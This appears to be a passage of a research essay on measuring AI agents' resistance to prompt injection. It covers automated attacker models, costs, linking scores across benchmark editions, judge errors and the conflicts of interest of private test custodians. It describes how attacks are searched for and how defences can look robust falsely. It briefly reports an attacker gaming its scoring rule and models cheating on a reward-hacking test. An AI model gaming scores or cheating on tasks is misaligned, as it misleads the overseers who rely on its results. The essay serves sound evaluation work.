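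Gray Swan sells both human contests and Shade, and it trains Shade on contest data. Even if Shade now beats most contestants, some of its skill comes from them, and it may need new contests to keep up. Shi and colleagues give a more modest reason for automating. They found their first successful injections against Gemini by hand but could not keep testing that way as new model versions arrived. A fair comparison would give people and programs the same new models, scenarios, feedback and budget.

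### What an automated test costs

Automated attacks can be very cheap against a weak target. Shi and colleagues put the cost of making a highly successful attack string against Gemini 2.0 Flash at less than $10. The number of queries also depends heavily on the attack method. For one calendar scenario, TAP needed 4,320 queries to find a string that succeeded at least 98% of the time, while beam search needed 125,188.

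Each query to an agent runs a whole task. An AgentDojo scenario cost 5.6 cents to run on GPT-4o in 2024. At that price, the full budget of 800 queries in Nasr and colleagues' search would cost about $45 per scenario, not counting the attacker model and the critic. The median search against Gemini 2.5 Pro without defences needed 13 queries, which would cost about 73 cents at the same price. Resistant models are the most expensive to test, because the attacker uses more of its budget in every scenario it fails to break.

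Shade's two tests make 10,800 attempts on each configuration of a model, nearly as many as the 12,000 that Arena contestants made on Opus 4.5. At the same 5.6 cents each, those attempts would cost about $600, compared with about $1,800 in prizes for the contestants, not counting model calls. Coding and screen tasks probably cost more per run. The estimate leaves out the cost of training the attacker. OpenAI calls its training "high-compute" but gives no figure, and Anthropic gives none for Shade. Training is a large one-time expense and each later test adds little, so it suits a developer that tests many models better than a university group that tests a few.

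### Objections and replies

A low attack success rate may mean only that the attacker was weak. In Google's tests of a Gemini 2.5 model on one calendar scenario, beam search succeeded 0% of the time and TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time, so a developer that ran only beam search could have reported a perfect result.

A defence can also disrupt the search for attacks without protecting the agent against them. Shi and colleagues tested each of eight defences with three attack methods. In 8 of the 24 cases, strings written for the undefended model worked better against the defended model than strings written for it. The researchers suspect that the defences gave the search noisy feedback while leaving the agent vulnerable.

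Evaluators should run several kinds of attacker, replay old attack strings, and check that each attacker can break a model already known to be weak. They should also publish the attack success rate at each number of tries. If the rate is still rising when the budget runs out, as it was in Kurakin and colleagues' search against Gemini 4 Argon, the score reflects the budget as much as the model. A flat curve is better evidence, though a search can also stall because it has stopped producing new kinds of attack. Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust. They give the attacker a very large budget, as is normal in computer security. A company deciding whether to release an agent may care more about what an attack costs a criminal, so it needs the success rate at every number of tries.

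Attackers also tend to repeat themselves, and some automated tools collect thousands of strings that use only a few techniques. A grid like the one in Nasr and colleagues' search keeps strings of different lengths and styles, but they may still use the same technique. That search did try many disguises, languages and text formats. Attackers may also learn to exploit the scoring rule. One of Nasr and colleagues' attackers, whose task was to make a model output a certain word, earned a high score by repeating a string many times. The researchers therefore checked every reported attack by hand.

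An attacker model may refuse to write attacks, because developers train commercial models not to help with them. If evaluators don't track these refusals separately, they count as failed attacks and make the target look more secure. Suppose the attacker refuses in 30 of 100 scenarios and succeeds in 35 of the other 70. The attack success rate is 35% if refusals count as failures and 50% if they are left out. Reporting both figures shows the effect of refusals, but the refused scenarios remain untested, and they may be the ones with the most harmful goals. Evaluators can substitute harmless goals, which makes the test less realistic, or use a model without safety training, which few people outside the developers can get.

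A developer can also train its agent against the attacker that will later test it. OpenAI and Google improve their agents this way, and results from image recognition support the approach. Nasr and colleagues note that the training that produced real robustness there kept generating new attacks against the current model. But that training protected only against the kinds of attack it used. Gemini 2.5 improved most against beam search, and against TAP it did better with the email tool, which was in its training data, than with the calendar tool, which was not. A developer can keep one attacker for training and ask someone else to build another for the test. If the score comes from Shade, readers need to know whether the developer also trained on Shade's attacks.

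A strong private attacker model is dangerous if stolen, because the thief can keep writing new attacks with it, whereas a leaked set of attack strings loses value as developers block them. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their method, but argue that withholding it would be worse because developers would go on releasing defences that only appear to work. Their method is less useful to criminals than a finished model, because criminals would have to build the attacker and pay for it themselves.

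OpenAI's attacker has the advantage of practising with access to the target's private reasoning. A thief would lose that access but keep what the attacker learned in training. Developers can reduce the risk of theft by guarding the attacker as closely as their unreleased models and letting outside evaluators submit scenarios to it without receiving a copy. Outsiders would then have to trust the owner to run the same attacker, with the same effort, on its own agents and its competitors'.

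## Comparing scores when the attacks change

New editions and attacker models keep a test current by changing its attacks, so two scores taken a year apart may differ because the agents differ, the attacks differ, or both. Suppose Dana's employer reads that its current email assistant has an attack success rate (ASR) of 4% and a proposed replacement has 8%. The replacement could still be safer if it was tested on a newer and harder edition.

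### Rerunning, repeating and comparing

A test can be "reproducible" in three senses. Researchers can rerun it, giving the same attack strings to the same model with the same judge and settings, to check a published figure. They can repeat the procedure, collecting or generating new attacks in the same way, to see whether the result holds. Or they can compare across editions, using scores from different attack sets to decide which model is more secure.

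| Design | Rerun the same test | Repeat the procedure with new attacks | Compare scores from different dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public static set | Anyone can | Difficult, because the authors wrote the attacks once by hand | Easy, but later developers may have trained on the attacks |
| Private fixed set | Only the custodian can | Only if the custodian recorded how it chose the attacks | The custodian can, until the set leaks |
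| Editions from competitions | The custodian can, and so can others once it publishes an edition | Possible, but the contestants will differ | Only by linking the editions |
| Attacks generated during the test | Only by replaying saved strings, which is a weaker test | Anyone with the same attacker model and budget can | Only while the attacker and budget stay the same |

Reporting the cost of a successful attack is one way to make results comparable when a test is repeated over time. The research group FAR.AI did this for jailbreaks in July 2026 (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each model, drawing on more than 60 public techniques. It then estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The cost was about $58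 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could conclude only that the cost was above $14,200.

The dollar cost of breaking a model is not tied to one edition of an attack set, but it still depends on the procedure used to measure it. If FAR.AI added 30 new techniques next year, the cost of breaking an unchanged model could fall.

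### Linking two editions

A custodian can estimate which of two editions of an attack set is harder by including some of the same attacks in both, or by testing some of the same models on both. Exam boards that set a new exam every year often do the same, by repeating some questions or giving both exams to one group of candidates.

Suppose a custodian tests two older models, A and B, on both the old and new editions of its attack set, and later tests a newer model on only the new edition.

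| Model | ASR on the old edition | ASR on the new edition | New divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 3 |
| B | 4% | 12% | 3 |
| Newcomer | About 2.7% (estimated) | 8% | 3 (assumed) |

Both older models did three times as badly on the new edition as on the old one, so the custodian divides the new model's 8% by three. The result, about 2.7%, is lower than B's published 4%, so the new model seems more resistant than B even though its unadjusted score is twice as high.

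Sampling error is modest if the sets are large and varied. With 1,000 independent attacks in each edition, the 95% interval around 2.7% runs from about 2.0% to 3.5%. If repeated templates reduce each edition to the equivalent of 150 independent attacks, the interval widens to about 1.3% to 5.4%.

The larger risk is assuming that the new edition raises every model's ASR by the same factor. Suppose half of the new edition's attacks use the old edition's techniques and half use a technique the old edition lacked. The two newcomers below have the same score on the new edition.

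| Model | Known techniques (all of the old edition) | New technique | New edition overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 4% | 20% | 12% |
| Newcomer C | 1% | 15% | 8% |
| Newcomer D | 12% | 4% | 8% |

Linking gives both new models an estimated 2.7% on the old edition. Their true rates there are 1% for C and 12% for D, whose developer may have trained it heavily against the new technique. D is less resistant to the old attacks than either older model, but its overall score doesn't show this. Checking that the older models agree would not have exposed the error, because the ratio was exactly 3 for both A and B. Publishing the ASR for each technique or running the new models on the old edition would have exposed it.

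A constant ratio also fails when rates are high, because a model with 40% on the old edition would get 120% on the new one. Custodians can avoid this by using odds, the number of successes divided by the number of failures. With odds, that model's estimate would be about 70%, and the newcomer's would fall only from 2.7% to between 2.2% and 2.6%.

Real results give the assumption mixed support. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ASR was 5.3 times as high on the benchmark drawn from the Arena contest as in the contest itself, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 5 times as high. But when Chen and colleagues switched from trying old injections once to rewriting injections repeatedly, ASR rose 15-fold for Claude Sonnet 5 and about 160-fold for Kimi K2.

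Three Anthropic models rank in a different order on two tests, so no single conversion factor can translate scores from one test to the other. On the indirect prompt injection (IPI) benchmark that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 5, Schneier gives attack success rates within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.9% for Sonnet 5. On the company's browser test, with extended reasoning and no safeguards, Anthropic reports per-attempt rates of 3.70%, 29.7% and 0.93%. Sonnet 5 therefore had the highest rate on the first test and the lowest on the second. Scaling its IPI rate by the ratio between Opus 5's two rates would predict 10.9% in the browser, and using Mythos 5's ratio would predict 67%. These are different tests that count attempts differently, so two editions of one benchmark should agree better than this.

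Linking scores through shared attacks means old models don't have to be kept running, but shared attacks have had longer to leak. Suppose a new model's developer has blocked many of them, so the model's ASR is 1% on the shared attacks and 10% on the rest. The custodian would conclude that the rest are ten times as hard to resist, and would overestimate the model's resistance.

The Arena's plan for regular updates does not call for editions to share attacks or models. If Dziemian and colleagues followed it literally, two editions could have neither in common, and nobody could convert a score on one into a score on the other.

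### Changes to the judge

A change in grading can change a score even when the model and the attacks stay the same. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, gives results on 19 scenarios from the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. In a note under the chart, Anthropic says that it and Gray Swan had "identified and corrected grading issues in the benchmark", so the numbers may differ from those in earlier cards. The note does not give the size or direction of the change.

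Older figures are still in circulation. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that Opus 4.5's ASR on a Gray Swan benchmark rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 63% within a hundred attempts. Comparing these figures with the April chart would mix the effects of a change of model and a change of grading. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports the same rates but attributes them to coding environments, without naming the benchmark.

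Small judging errors matter most when a score counts any success within many attempts. If a judge wrongly accepts 0.5% of failed attacks, independently each time, a model that resists every attack gets an ASR of 0.5% with one attempt and 39% with 100. Correcting that judge would look like a large gain in security. In practice, judges tend to repeat their errors on the same attacks, which makes the effect smaller.

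Commercial tools have the same problem. In release notes from August 2025, the security company CalypsoAI (2025) announced a new checker that reads only the model's response, not the attack, to decide whether the model refused. The company promised a major reduction in false positives, so customers could expect their scores to change. The same update renamed the "July Attack Pack" as the August pack and the existing August pack as the September pack. A customer who had filed a report on the August pack would now find different attacks under that name.

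A change of judge is the easiest change for custodians to correct for, provided they saved the agents' full transcripts. They can run the new judge on the old transcripts and publish both sets of scores without rerunning the agents. They can also use the transcripts to test the judge's settings. The Arena's organisers chose their threshold of 7 from experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the contest's data. Rejudging the transcripts with thresholds of 6 and 8 would show how much the ranking depends on that choice.

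### Changes to the test

Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 in May 2026 used ART, according to VentureBeat, and its card for Opus 5 in July used the IPI benchmark. Anthropic also ran Opus 4.8 on the IPI benchmark, which is good practice because it lets readers compare the two models directly (5.5% and 2.0% within 15 attempts).

The move to Indirect Prompt Injection Benchmark 2.0 is harder to follow because Gray Swan's changelog entry of 2 December 2026 does not list which attacks or scenarios are new. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports scores from the tracker that month. Within 15 attacks, Gemini 4 Argon was compromised 2.3% of the time, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%. Anthropic's models were close behind the two leaders.

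Argon's 2.3% and Opus 5's 2.0% from July do not show that Opus 5 is slightly safer, even though both figures allow 15 tries and come from Gray Swan's injection tests. In September Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the external IPI benchmark, so its best score by then was presumably 2.0% or lower. If the December chart had used the same attacks, settings and models, an Anthropic model should have led it, but none did. The attacks had most likely changed, though the tracker may also have left out Anthropic's most resistant models or run them with different settings. A list of the models scored on both editions would show what changed.

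Anthropic's browser test shows how misleading such a comparison can be. When Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 reached near-zero attack success rates on the automated version, professional red teamers developed new attacks against Opus 4.6. Anthropic then ran these attacks on other models, making ten attempts in each of 148 environments. At least one attempt succeeded in 80.41% of environments for Opus 4.6, 55.41% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.68% (one environment) for Mythos Preview. On the later version, with attacks developed against Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 had an ASR of 29.7% per attempt.

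The change in attacks can explain the rise from 0.68% to 29.7% between the two Mythos models, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that security collapsed. The change in unit can't explain it, because a rate per attempt is never higher than the rate per environment when every environment gets the same number of attempts. Anthropic warned that attacks found against Opus 4.6 might miss weaknesses specific to Mythos Preview, which would again bias the comparison in favour of the newer model. Running Mythos Preview on the later attacks would show how much of the difference comes from the models.

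### Changes to the model

Older models can link scores from different tests only if someone can still run them. Anthropic retired the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that CAISI attacked for its January 2025 post, so outsiders can no longer check the 11% and 81% figures, and the model cannot link those results to any later test.

Different systems may also answer under the same model name. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that, before Anthropic withdrew the model, professional testers could not readily tell whether they were getting a top-tier model or a lesser one under the same name. With some of Anthropic's safeguards, a different model answers when a classifier flags a request. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 includes some results with this kind of fallback, to Opus 4.8. In an injection test, the attacks most likely to trigger the classifier may be the ones that matter most, so the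 score would partly measure the fallback model. Evaluators need to record which model answered each request.

Reasoning modes also complicate comparisons. On Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of 31.5% with extended reasoning and 17.8% without it, while Opus 5's rates were 3.70% and 4.30%. The rate therefore fell by a factor of 8.5 with reasoning and about four without it, and both are fair measures of the improvement.

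Reasoning can also lower the ASR. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that turning it on for Grok 4.1 Fast cut the ASR from 88.3% to 43.5% in attacks spread over several messages. To compare a newer model with an older one that has no reasoning mode, the evaluator has to turn reasoning off, as the Arena's organisers did for most models. But customers may never use the newer model that way. Testing it with reasoning both on and off takes twice as many runs, but shows how it compares with the older model and how well it resists attacks when reasoning is on.

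Scores vary by chance even when everything else is fixed. The Cisco study recommends holding back a model for review if it does more than 3 points worse than its predecessor on certain attacks. If two equally resistant models have a true ASR of 10% and each is tested on its own sample of 500 attacks, the newer one will appear more than 3 points worse about 6% of the time. Using the same 500 attacks for both reduces this risk, because an unusually hard sample then affects both models, but testing each release on a new edition loses that advantage.

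### Two precedents for changing tests

Antivirus testers once relied on the WildList, begun in 1993, which recorded viruses that volunteers had found spreading among real users. The magazine Virus Bulletin gave its VB100 award to products that detected every virus on the list with no false alarms. Vendors could get the samples, so a product could pass by recognising each one. By the late 2000s, criminals were producing new variants far faster than a monthly list could record them.

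Antivirus testers moved towards current samples. The Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives exposes up-to-date products to malicious web pages found shortly before the test. The pages may vanish soon after, so nobody can rerun the test exactly. To keep the comparison fair, the laboratory exposes all the products to the same threats at the same time. A product's score means little without its competitors' scores from the same month.

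In 2009, Virus Bulletin set a date on which it froze the antivirus products it was testing, then scored samples collected in the weeks before the freeze separately from those collected in the week after. An injection benchmark could likewise score attacks collected before and after a model's release separately. If the model did much worse on the newer attacks, that would suggest the developer had prepared for the older ones, although the newer attacks might also be harder.

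Antivirus testing is only a partial precedent. Antivirus laboratories get a steady supply of working samples from criminals, but the injections that Chen and colleagues took from live websites rarely worked. Competing antivirus products also stay on sale together for years, so testers can include them all every month, whereas AI developers replace their models within months.

Capability benchmarks deal with dates more directly. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, records when each problem became public, so an evaluator can exclude problems that are older than a model's training cut-off. To compare two models with different cut-offs, the evaluator has to test both on problems from the same period, starting after the later cut-off. LiveBench, a broader test, changes its questions in dated releases and delays publishing the newest questions.

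A date is less informative for an attack than for a programming problem, which is usually new when its authors publish it. An attack string collected yesterday may use a technique from 2023. Each edition of an attack set should therefore list when its techniques first appeared as well as when contestants wrote the strings.

### A routine for custodians and its cost

A custodian that publishes an edition every quarter could combine these methods as follows:

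1. It gives each edition a permanent name with a date, and never reuses the name. Every score carries that name, the judge's version, the model's exact version and settings, and the number of tries.
2. It chooses four anchor models that span the range of resistance, and runs each of them three times on every edition.
3. It runs each newcomer on the current edition and on the one before, while the older edition is still private.
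4. It publishes the older edition once those runs are finished, unless the attacks are still too dangerous to release, so that outsiders can rerun the old scores.
5. It ranks models only within an edition. Where it converts a score between editions, it labels the result an estimate and gives an interval.

A custodian can store open-weight models and run them as anchors indefinitely, but these are often less resistant to attacks. Anchors with an ASR of 50% or 90% give little guidance on how an edition affects a model near 2%. The more resistant anchors will mostly be closed models, which their developers can retire at any time. The custodian can replace each one before it is retired by running the old and new anchors together on at least one edition.

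Each replacement adds a link to the chain of conversions between editions. In the worked example with 1,000 independent attacks, the conversion factor alone has a standard error of about 9%. Over four links, this doubles to about 18%, and errors from the constant-ratio assumption may also accumulate. Comparisons over one or two editions are therefore much safer than comparisons over several years.

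The model calls are affordable. Running 2,679 attacks, the size of the Arena's benchmark, costs about $150 at AgentDojo's 2024 price of 5.6 cents per scenario. Running four anchors three times on each of four editions a year costs about $7,200. Testing 20 newcomers a year on the previous edition would add $3,000. The yearly total is about a quarter of the prize pool for one Arena contest. At $1 per attack, which long coding or screen tasks could reach, the total would be about $182,000.

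A generated test needs a different routine because its attacker changes. The custodian would keep the old attacker model and run both the old and new attackers on both the old and new agents. With 100 scenarios and 320 tries, the budget Kurakin and colleagues used, running one attacker on one agent costs at most about $1,800 at the same price, so all four combinations cost at most about $7,200. If the old attacker is a closed model that its developer has withdrawn, the custodian can't make this comparison.

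These estimates leave out staff time, which may well be the larger expense. Staff must keep the old scenarios and judges working as the underlying software changes, and check that any change in an anchor's score was not caused by a broken tool.

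## Whether a private test can be trusted

Even if a custodian names its editions, keeps anchor models and saves every transcript, readers still have to accept scores they cannot reproduce. Anyone who relies on a private score assumes five things: that the attacks exist and are strong, that the judge's verdicts are right, that the developer has not seen the attacks, that the custodian publishes every result, and that the custodian gains nothing from the outcome. Readers can check most of these themselves for a public test such as AgentDojo, but a private test needs separate evidence for each. A test can meet four of the five and still mislead, as when an honest custodian with weak attacks reports that every agent is safe.

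### What outsiders can tell from the results

If an injection benchmark compromises one model 94% of the time, that is some evidence that its attacks are strong, unless the custodian invented the figure. The 94% figure does not show that a model with a 2% score faced a serious test. The Arena's 276 attacks from Qwen had all beaten that model once, and none beat Claude Opus 4.5. The number of attacks in the set that have beaten a comparably resistant model is more useful evidence for a low score, and a custodian can publish it without revealing the attacks' text.

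Some custodians also limit what they claim. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says it deliberately left some attacks out of its jailbreak test and warns that its failure to break two of the models is "not a certificate of safety".

Outsiders have more trouble spotting the judge's errors in a private test because they cannot read the transcripts. Readers of the earlier ART benchmark scores had no way to find the grading issues that Anthropic and Gray Swan later corrected. Anthropic could find them, but a developer has much more reason to dispute a verdict that its model was hijacked than one that its model resisted. If no other outsiders read the transcripts, corrections will mostly lower attack success rates (ASRs), even if each correction is right.

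Whether a developer has seen the attacks is the hardest of the five to check, because every attack has to be processed on the developer's own servers. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in the Google DeepMind post *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that contracts and no-logging rules have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, from the non-profit OpenMined, describes the exposure as severe enough that some people doubt benchmark results altogether. Google needs outsiders to trust its past scores, and OpenMined develops software meant to replace contracts and no-logging rules, so both have an interest in the answer. Neither source gives evidence that would settle the question.

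Selective publication is also hard to detect. Companies tested by Gray Swan have often published its injection scores in their own documents, and The Decoder credits the chart of Claude Opus 4.5's scores to Anthropic. A company could leave out a bad score. VentureBeat found no injection figure in Google's launch materials for Gemini 3.

### Gray Swan and the companies it ranks

Two professors at Carnegie Mellon University, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, founded Gray Swan in 2023. Forbes reports that OpenAI became its first customer less than a month later, and that the leading AI laboratories still supply most of its revenue. Forbes names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance as customers. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), the company's announcement of a $40 million investment, reports that 11 recent system cards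 cite Gray Swan's evaluations.

Kolter also joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2024 and chairs its safety and security committee, which oversees major model releases. He has a duty to scrutinise OpenAI's models and a stake in Gray Swan, which OpenAI pays to test them. There is no evidence that this has changed a score. But his committee might have to consider a poor Gray Swan result for an OpenAI model, and readers cannot see how he separates the two roles.

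The company's commercial incentives conflict. Gentle scores might please the laboratories, which bring in most of its revenue, while harsh scores help it sell Cygnal, its filter, to businesses that worry about their agents. The laboratories pay for a reputation for rigour as well as a score, so a test that gave everyone good scores would soon be worth little to them.

The results make crude favouritism unlikely. On Gray Swan's test of reward hacking, where an agent cheats to complete a task, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. xAI and Google DeepMind are also customers, but xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Nvidia, which developed 12 new tests with Gray Swan, makes the model with the worst injection score.

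A subtler bias could arise even if every verdict is honest. Gray Swan's sales page for model builders advertises scores that compare successive training checkpoints, safeguard settings and competitors' models. Its private red-teaming service supplies transcripts and raw attempt data. A customer can therefore test its next model with Gray Swan's methods many times before release and fix what fails, while a company that buys nothing first encounters those methods in the public test. The customer's model might be safer as a result, but its score would also reflect practice against Gray Swan's methods.

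The Arena paper raises a similar question. UK AISI and several AI laboratories sponsored the contest, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the authors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came first. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last, and no Google employee is an author. Dziemian and colleagues disclose these affiliations. Hiding the models' names kept contestants from favouring one company, but a company that helped design the scenarios could still have had an advantage.

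### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a site that gathers the company's results for 17 benchmarks. iAfrica, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, says that the company funds its own public evaluations and controls its findings. The site also has an independence policy.

The tracker's injection scores range from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the second worst of the models it covers, at 64.7%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes the scores as the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks, so the rates for a single attack are presumably lower.

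If Gray Swan pays for an evaluation, the developer has no fee to withhold when it dislikes the result, but it can still take its other business elsewhere. If most of Gray Swan's revenue comes from laboratories, then they or its investors indirectly fund most of its public testing. Gray Swan's control over the findings prevents a developer from editing them, but it also means that only Gray Swan can correct them. An independence policy would most need to settle practical questions, such as who decides on OpenAI's scores when Kolter has a conflict of interest, and whether paying customers see results before publication.

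Gray Swan also promises to run each new release on its benchmarks and to publish every result. In early December its site listed 16 results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, nine for GPT-6.2 Sol and eight for Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan may not have run the other tests yet, or some may not suit every model. A list of the tests it had run, was running and had decided to skip would let readers tell whether its reporting was unfinished or selective.

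The tracker's changelog for 2 December suggests a more direct conflict of interest. It lists injection results for "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)". Gray Swan has used the name Cygnet for models it hardens itself, so this is most likely its own version of the Nvidia model that came last. If so, Gray Swan is scoring its own product on its own private test and listing it beside that model. The improvement could be real, but Gray Swan knows the attacks, writes the judge and sells the hardened model. Only an outside test of the same model could show whether the improvement comes from good engineering or from familiarity with the benchmark.

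### The FrontierMath precedent

Late disclosure of such ties led to a dispute over FrontierMath, a private mathematics test. The research institute Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 as a collection of hundreds of unpublished problems, of which no leading model had solved more than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI reported that its unreleased model o3 had solved about 25%. Epoch published a revised version of its paper the same day, thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark.

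OpenAI paid for the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark and had access to many of them, with their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

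Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that promise. The damage came because readers had assumed the test was independent and unseen, and it was neither. Epoch then published a fuller account of the arrangement and confirmed that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. Epoch also set aside about 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. When Epoch later added 50 harder problems, it withheld the solutions to 20 of them.

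Epoch also ran its own test of the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. This did not prove the 25% false, because the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems. Still, the independent test gave the public a score for the model people could buy.

Attack sets need a stricter version of these reforms. The custodian of a mathematics test can give the developer the questions and withhold the solutions. In an injection test, the attack string itself is the secret, so the custodian has to withhold the strings, and the developer's servers must not store them.

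The Arena's organisers handled disclosure better than Epoch did, because they named the sponsors and described the partners' access to data in the paper that announced the scores. A separate score on the attacks that a partner never received would serve the same purpose as FrontierMath's set-aside problems.

### Government institutes as custodians

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI sell no filters, and both have the full Arena data. Either could run the benchmark on a new model and publish the difference from Gray Swan's figure. However, UK AISI helped fund the contest and design its scenarios, CAISI contributed to the analysis method, and staff from both institutes co-wrote the paper. They are well placed to catch a wrong number, but this involvement makes it harder for them to say that the whole design is poor.

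CAISI and UK AISI have a mixed record on publishing, but they have not been timid. CAISI published the 81% attack success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from an American company. It has also reported that DeepSeek's models are more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones, a finding that suits the US government, which CAISI is part of. DeepSeek releases its models' weights, so anyone who doubts that finding can test the models without CAISI's permission. UK AISI says that in an early period it reported results for four large language models, released its evaluation software, and agreed on joint testing with its American counterpart.

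Both institutes rely on developers' goodwill to test models before release. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after launch. The institute said it would do joint research with the companies and give them feedback on safety improvements, but it did not commit to publishing scores.

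The Future of Life Institute (2025) examined the terms for external testers, who included government bodies and Gray Swan. Under one arrangement, testers may publish independently after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted their work. Under the other, the company gives its own summary of their main findings. Review can be harmless, because a developer may need to remove a working attack. But readers cannot tell whether a passage was removed for security or to avoid embarrassment, and a testing institute that objects publicly risks losing early access to the next model.

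### Developers and security vendors

When Anthropic tests a browser agent on its own private set, the company that sells the agent also controls the attacks, the verdicts and the decision to publish. The best reason to take the results seriously is that Anthropic has published failures. It reported failure rates of 31.5% per attempt for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.7% for Claude Mythos 5. A company would have little reason to invent rates that high, and they show that the test could find weaknesses. This makes the near-zero rates for later models more believable. However, bad figures for an old model also make its successor look better, so publishing them hurts the developer less than it may seem.

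A developer can invite outsiders to review its testing rather than repeat it. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible and measured what that version could do. Because this was expensive to repeat, OpenAI shared transcripts and methods with outside assessors over several weeks and collected their recommendations. The same approach would suit a private injection test. Assessors could read transcripts, dispute verdicts and judge whether the attacks were serious, though they would still depend on the company to show them everything.

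Security vendors benefit more consistently from reporting high attack success rates. PromptArmor, a company that helps businesses manage risks from AI products, runs a private benchmark of attacks found by its own researchers. *FrontierBreach* reports attack success rates from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5, with an average of 34.9% across the first 21 models. The company advertises the highest rates against leading models from every provider. Because it competes on the strength of its attacks, there is reason to believe they are strong. But a lenient judge would also produce high rates, so what the benchmark counts as a success deserves close scrutiny.

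PromptArmor describes FrontierBreach as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's tracker shows the same model compromised 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. PromptArmor may have written this before the tracker appeared.

### Hash commitments

Nick Winter of Gray Swan said at the tracker's launch that the field needs evidence people can verify and challenge. Keeping attacks secret makes both difficult, but a custodian can open parts of the process to scrutiny without publishing the attack strings.

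A hash commitment shows that a custodian has not swapped its attacks. Before the test, the custodian puts every attack string into one file, adds a long random number and runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into 64 characters. It publishes those characters and keeps the file and the random number secret. When it retires the edition, it publishes both, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If the characters match, the custodian had this exact file when it published the hash, because nobody knows how to construct a second file that gives the same result.

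A matching hash does not show that the custodian ran the attacks, that they were strong, that the judge was right or that no developer had a copy. It shows that the strings were written by a certain date, but they may be years older. Until the file is opened, outsiders cannot tell from the hash what the file contains, or even whether it contains attacks.

A dishonest custodian could also commit to 20 sets, run them all, and open only the one whose scores it liked. To prevent this, a custodian can number its commitments in a public list and set a date for opening each one. Anyone could then see if an entry was still closed after its date.

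The random number is needed because, without it, a developer could hash the suspicious requests in its own logs, compare the results with the custodian's published hash of each string and learn exactly which requests came from the test. It could then add those strings to its training data.

### Samples for an auditor

Publishing a whole edition exposes its attacks, some of which stay dangerous for years. A tree of hashes lets a custodian reveal a few attack strings to an auditor and keep the rest secret. The custodian hashes each string together with its own random number, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, which it publishes. For a set the size of the Arena's, with 2,679 attacks, the auditor can confirm that a string belongs to the committed set using only the string, its random number and 12 other hashes.

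A custodian could use this to let an auditor check the results as well as the attacks:

1. The custodian publishes one hash for the attack set before the test.
2. After the test, it publishes a second hash that covers every transcript and verdict.
3. A public random draw, made after both hashes are out, selects the entries to open. The custodian must not make the selection. The US standards agency NIST, for example, has run a service that publishes new random numbers every minute.
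4. The auditor reads the selected transcripts, judges them again and reruns some of the attacks.

Checking a random sample of verdicts catches widespread errors with little work. If 5% of 2,679 verdicts are wrong, a random sample of 60 will contain at least one of them about 95% of the time. Sampling works much less well for the most resistant models. If 12 of 1,130 attacks succeeded and the custodian recorded ten of those as failures, the published score would be 0.2% instead of 1.1%. A random sample of 60 would include at least one of the ten only about 42% of the time.

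The auditor can do better by rereading every recorded attack success, since there are few, and sampling most of the other cases lightly. The exceptions are cases in which the agent took the harmful action but the judge marked the attack as failed because of the agent's final reply. The auditor should reread all of those too.

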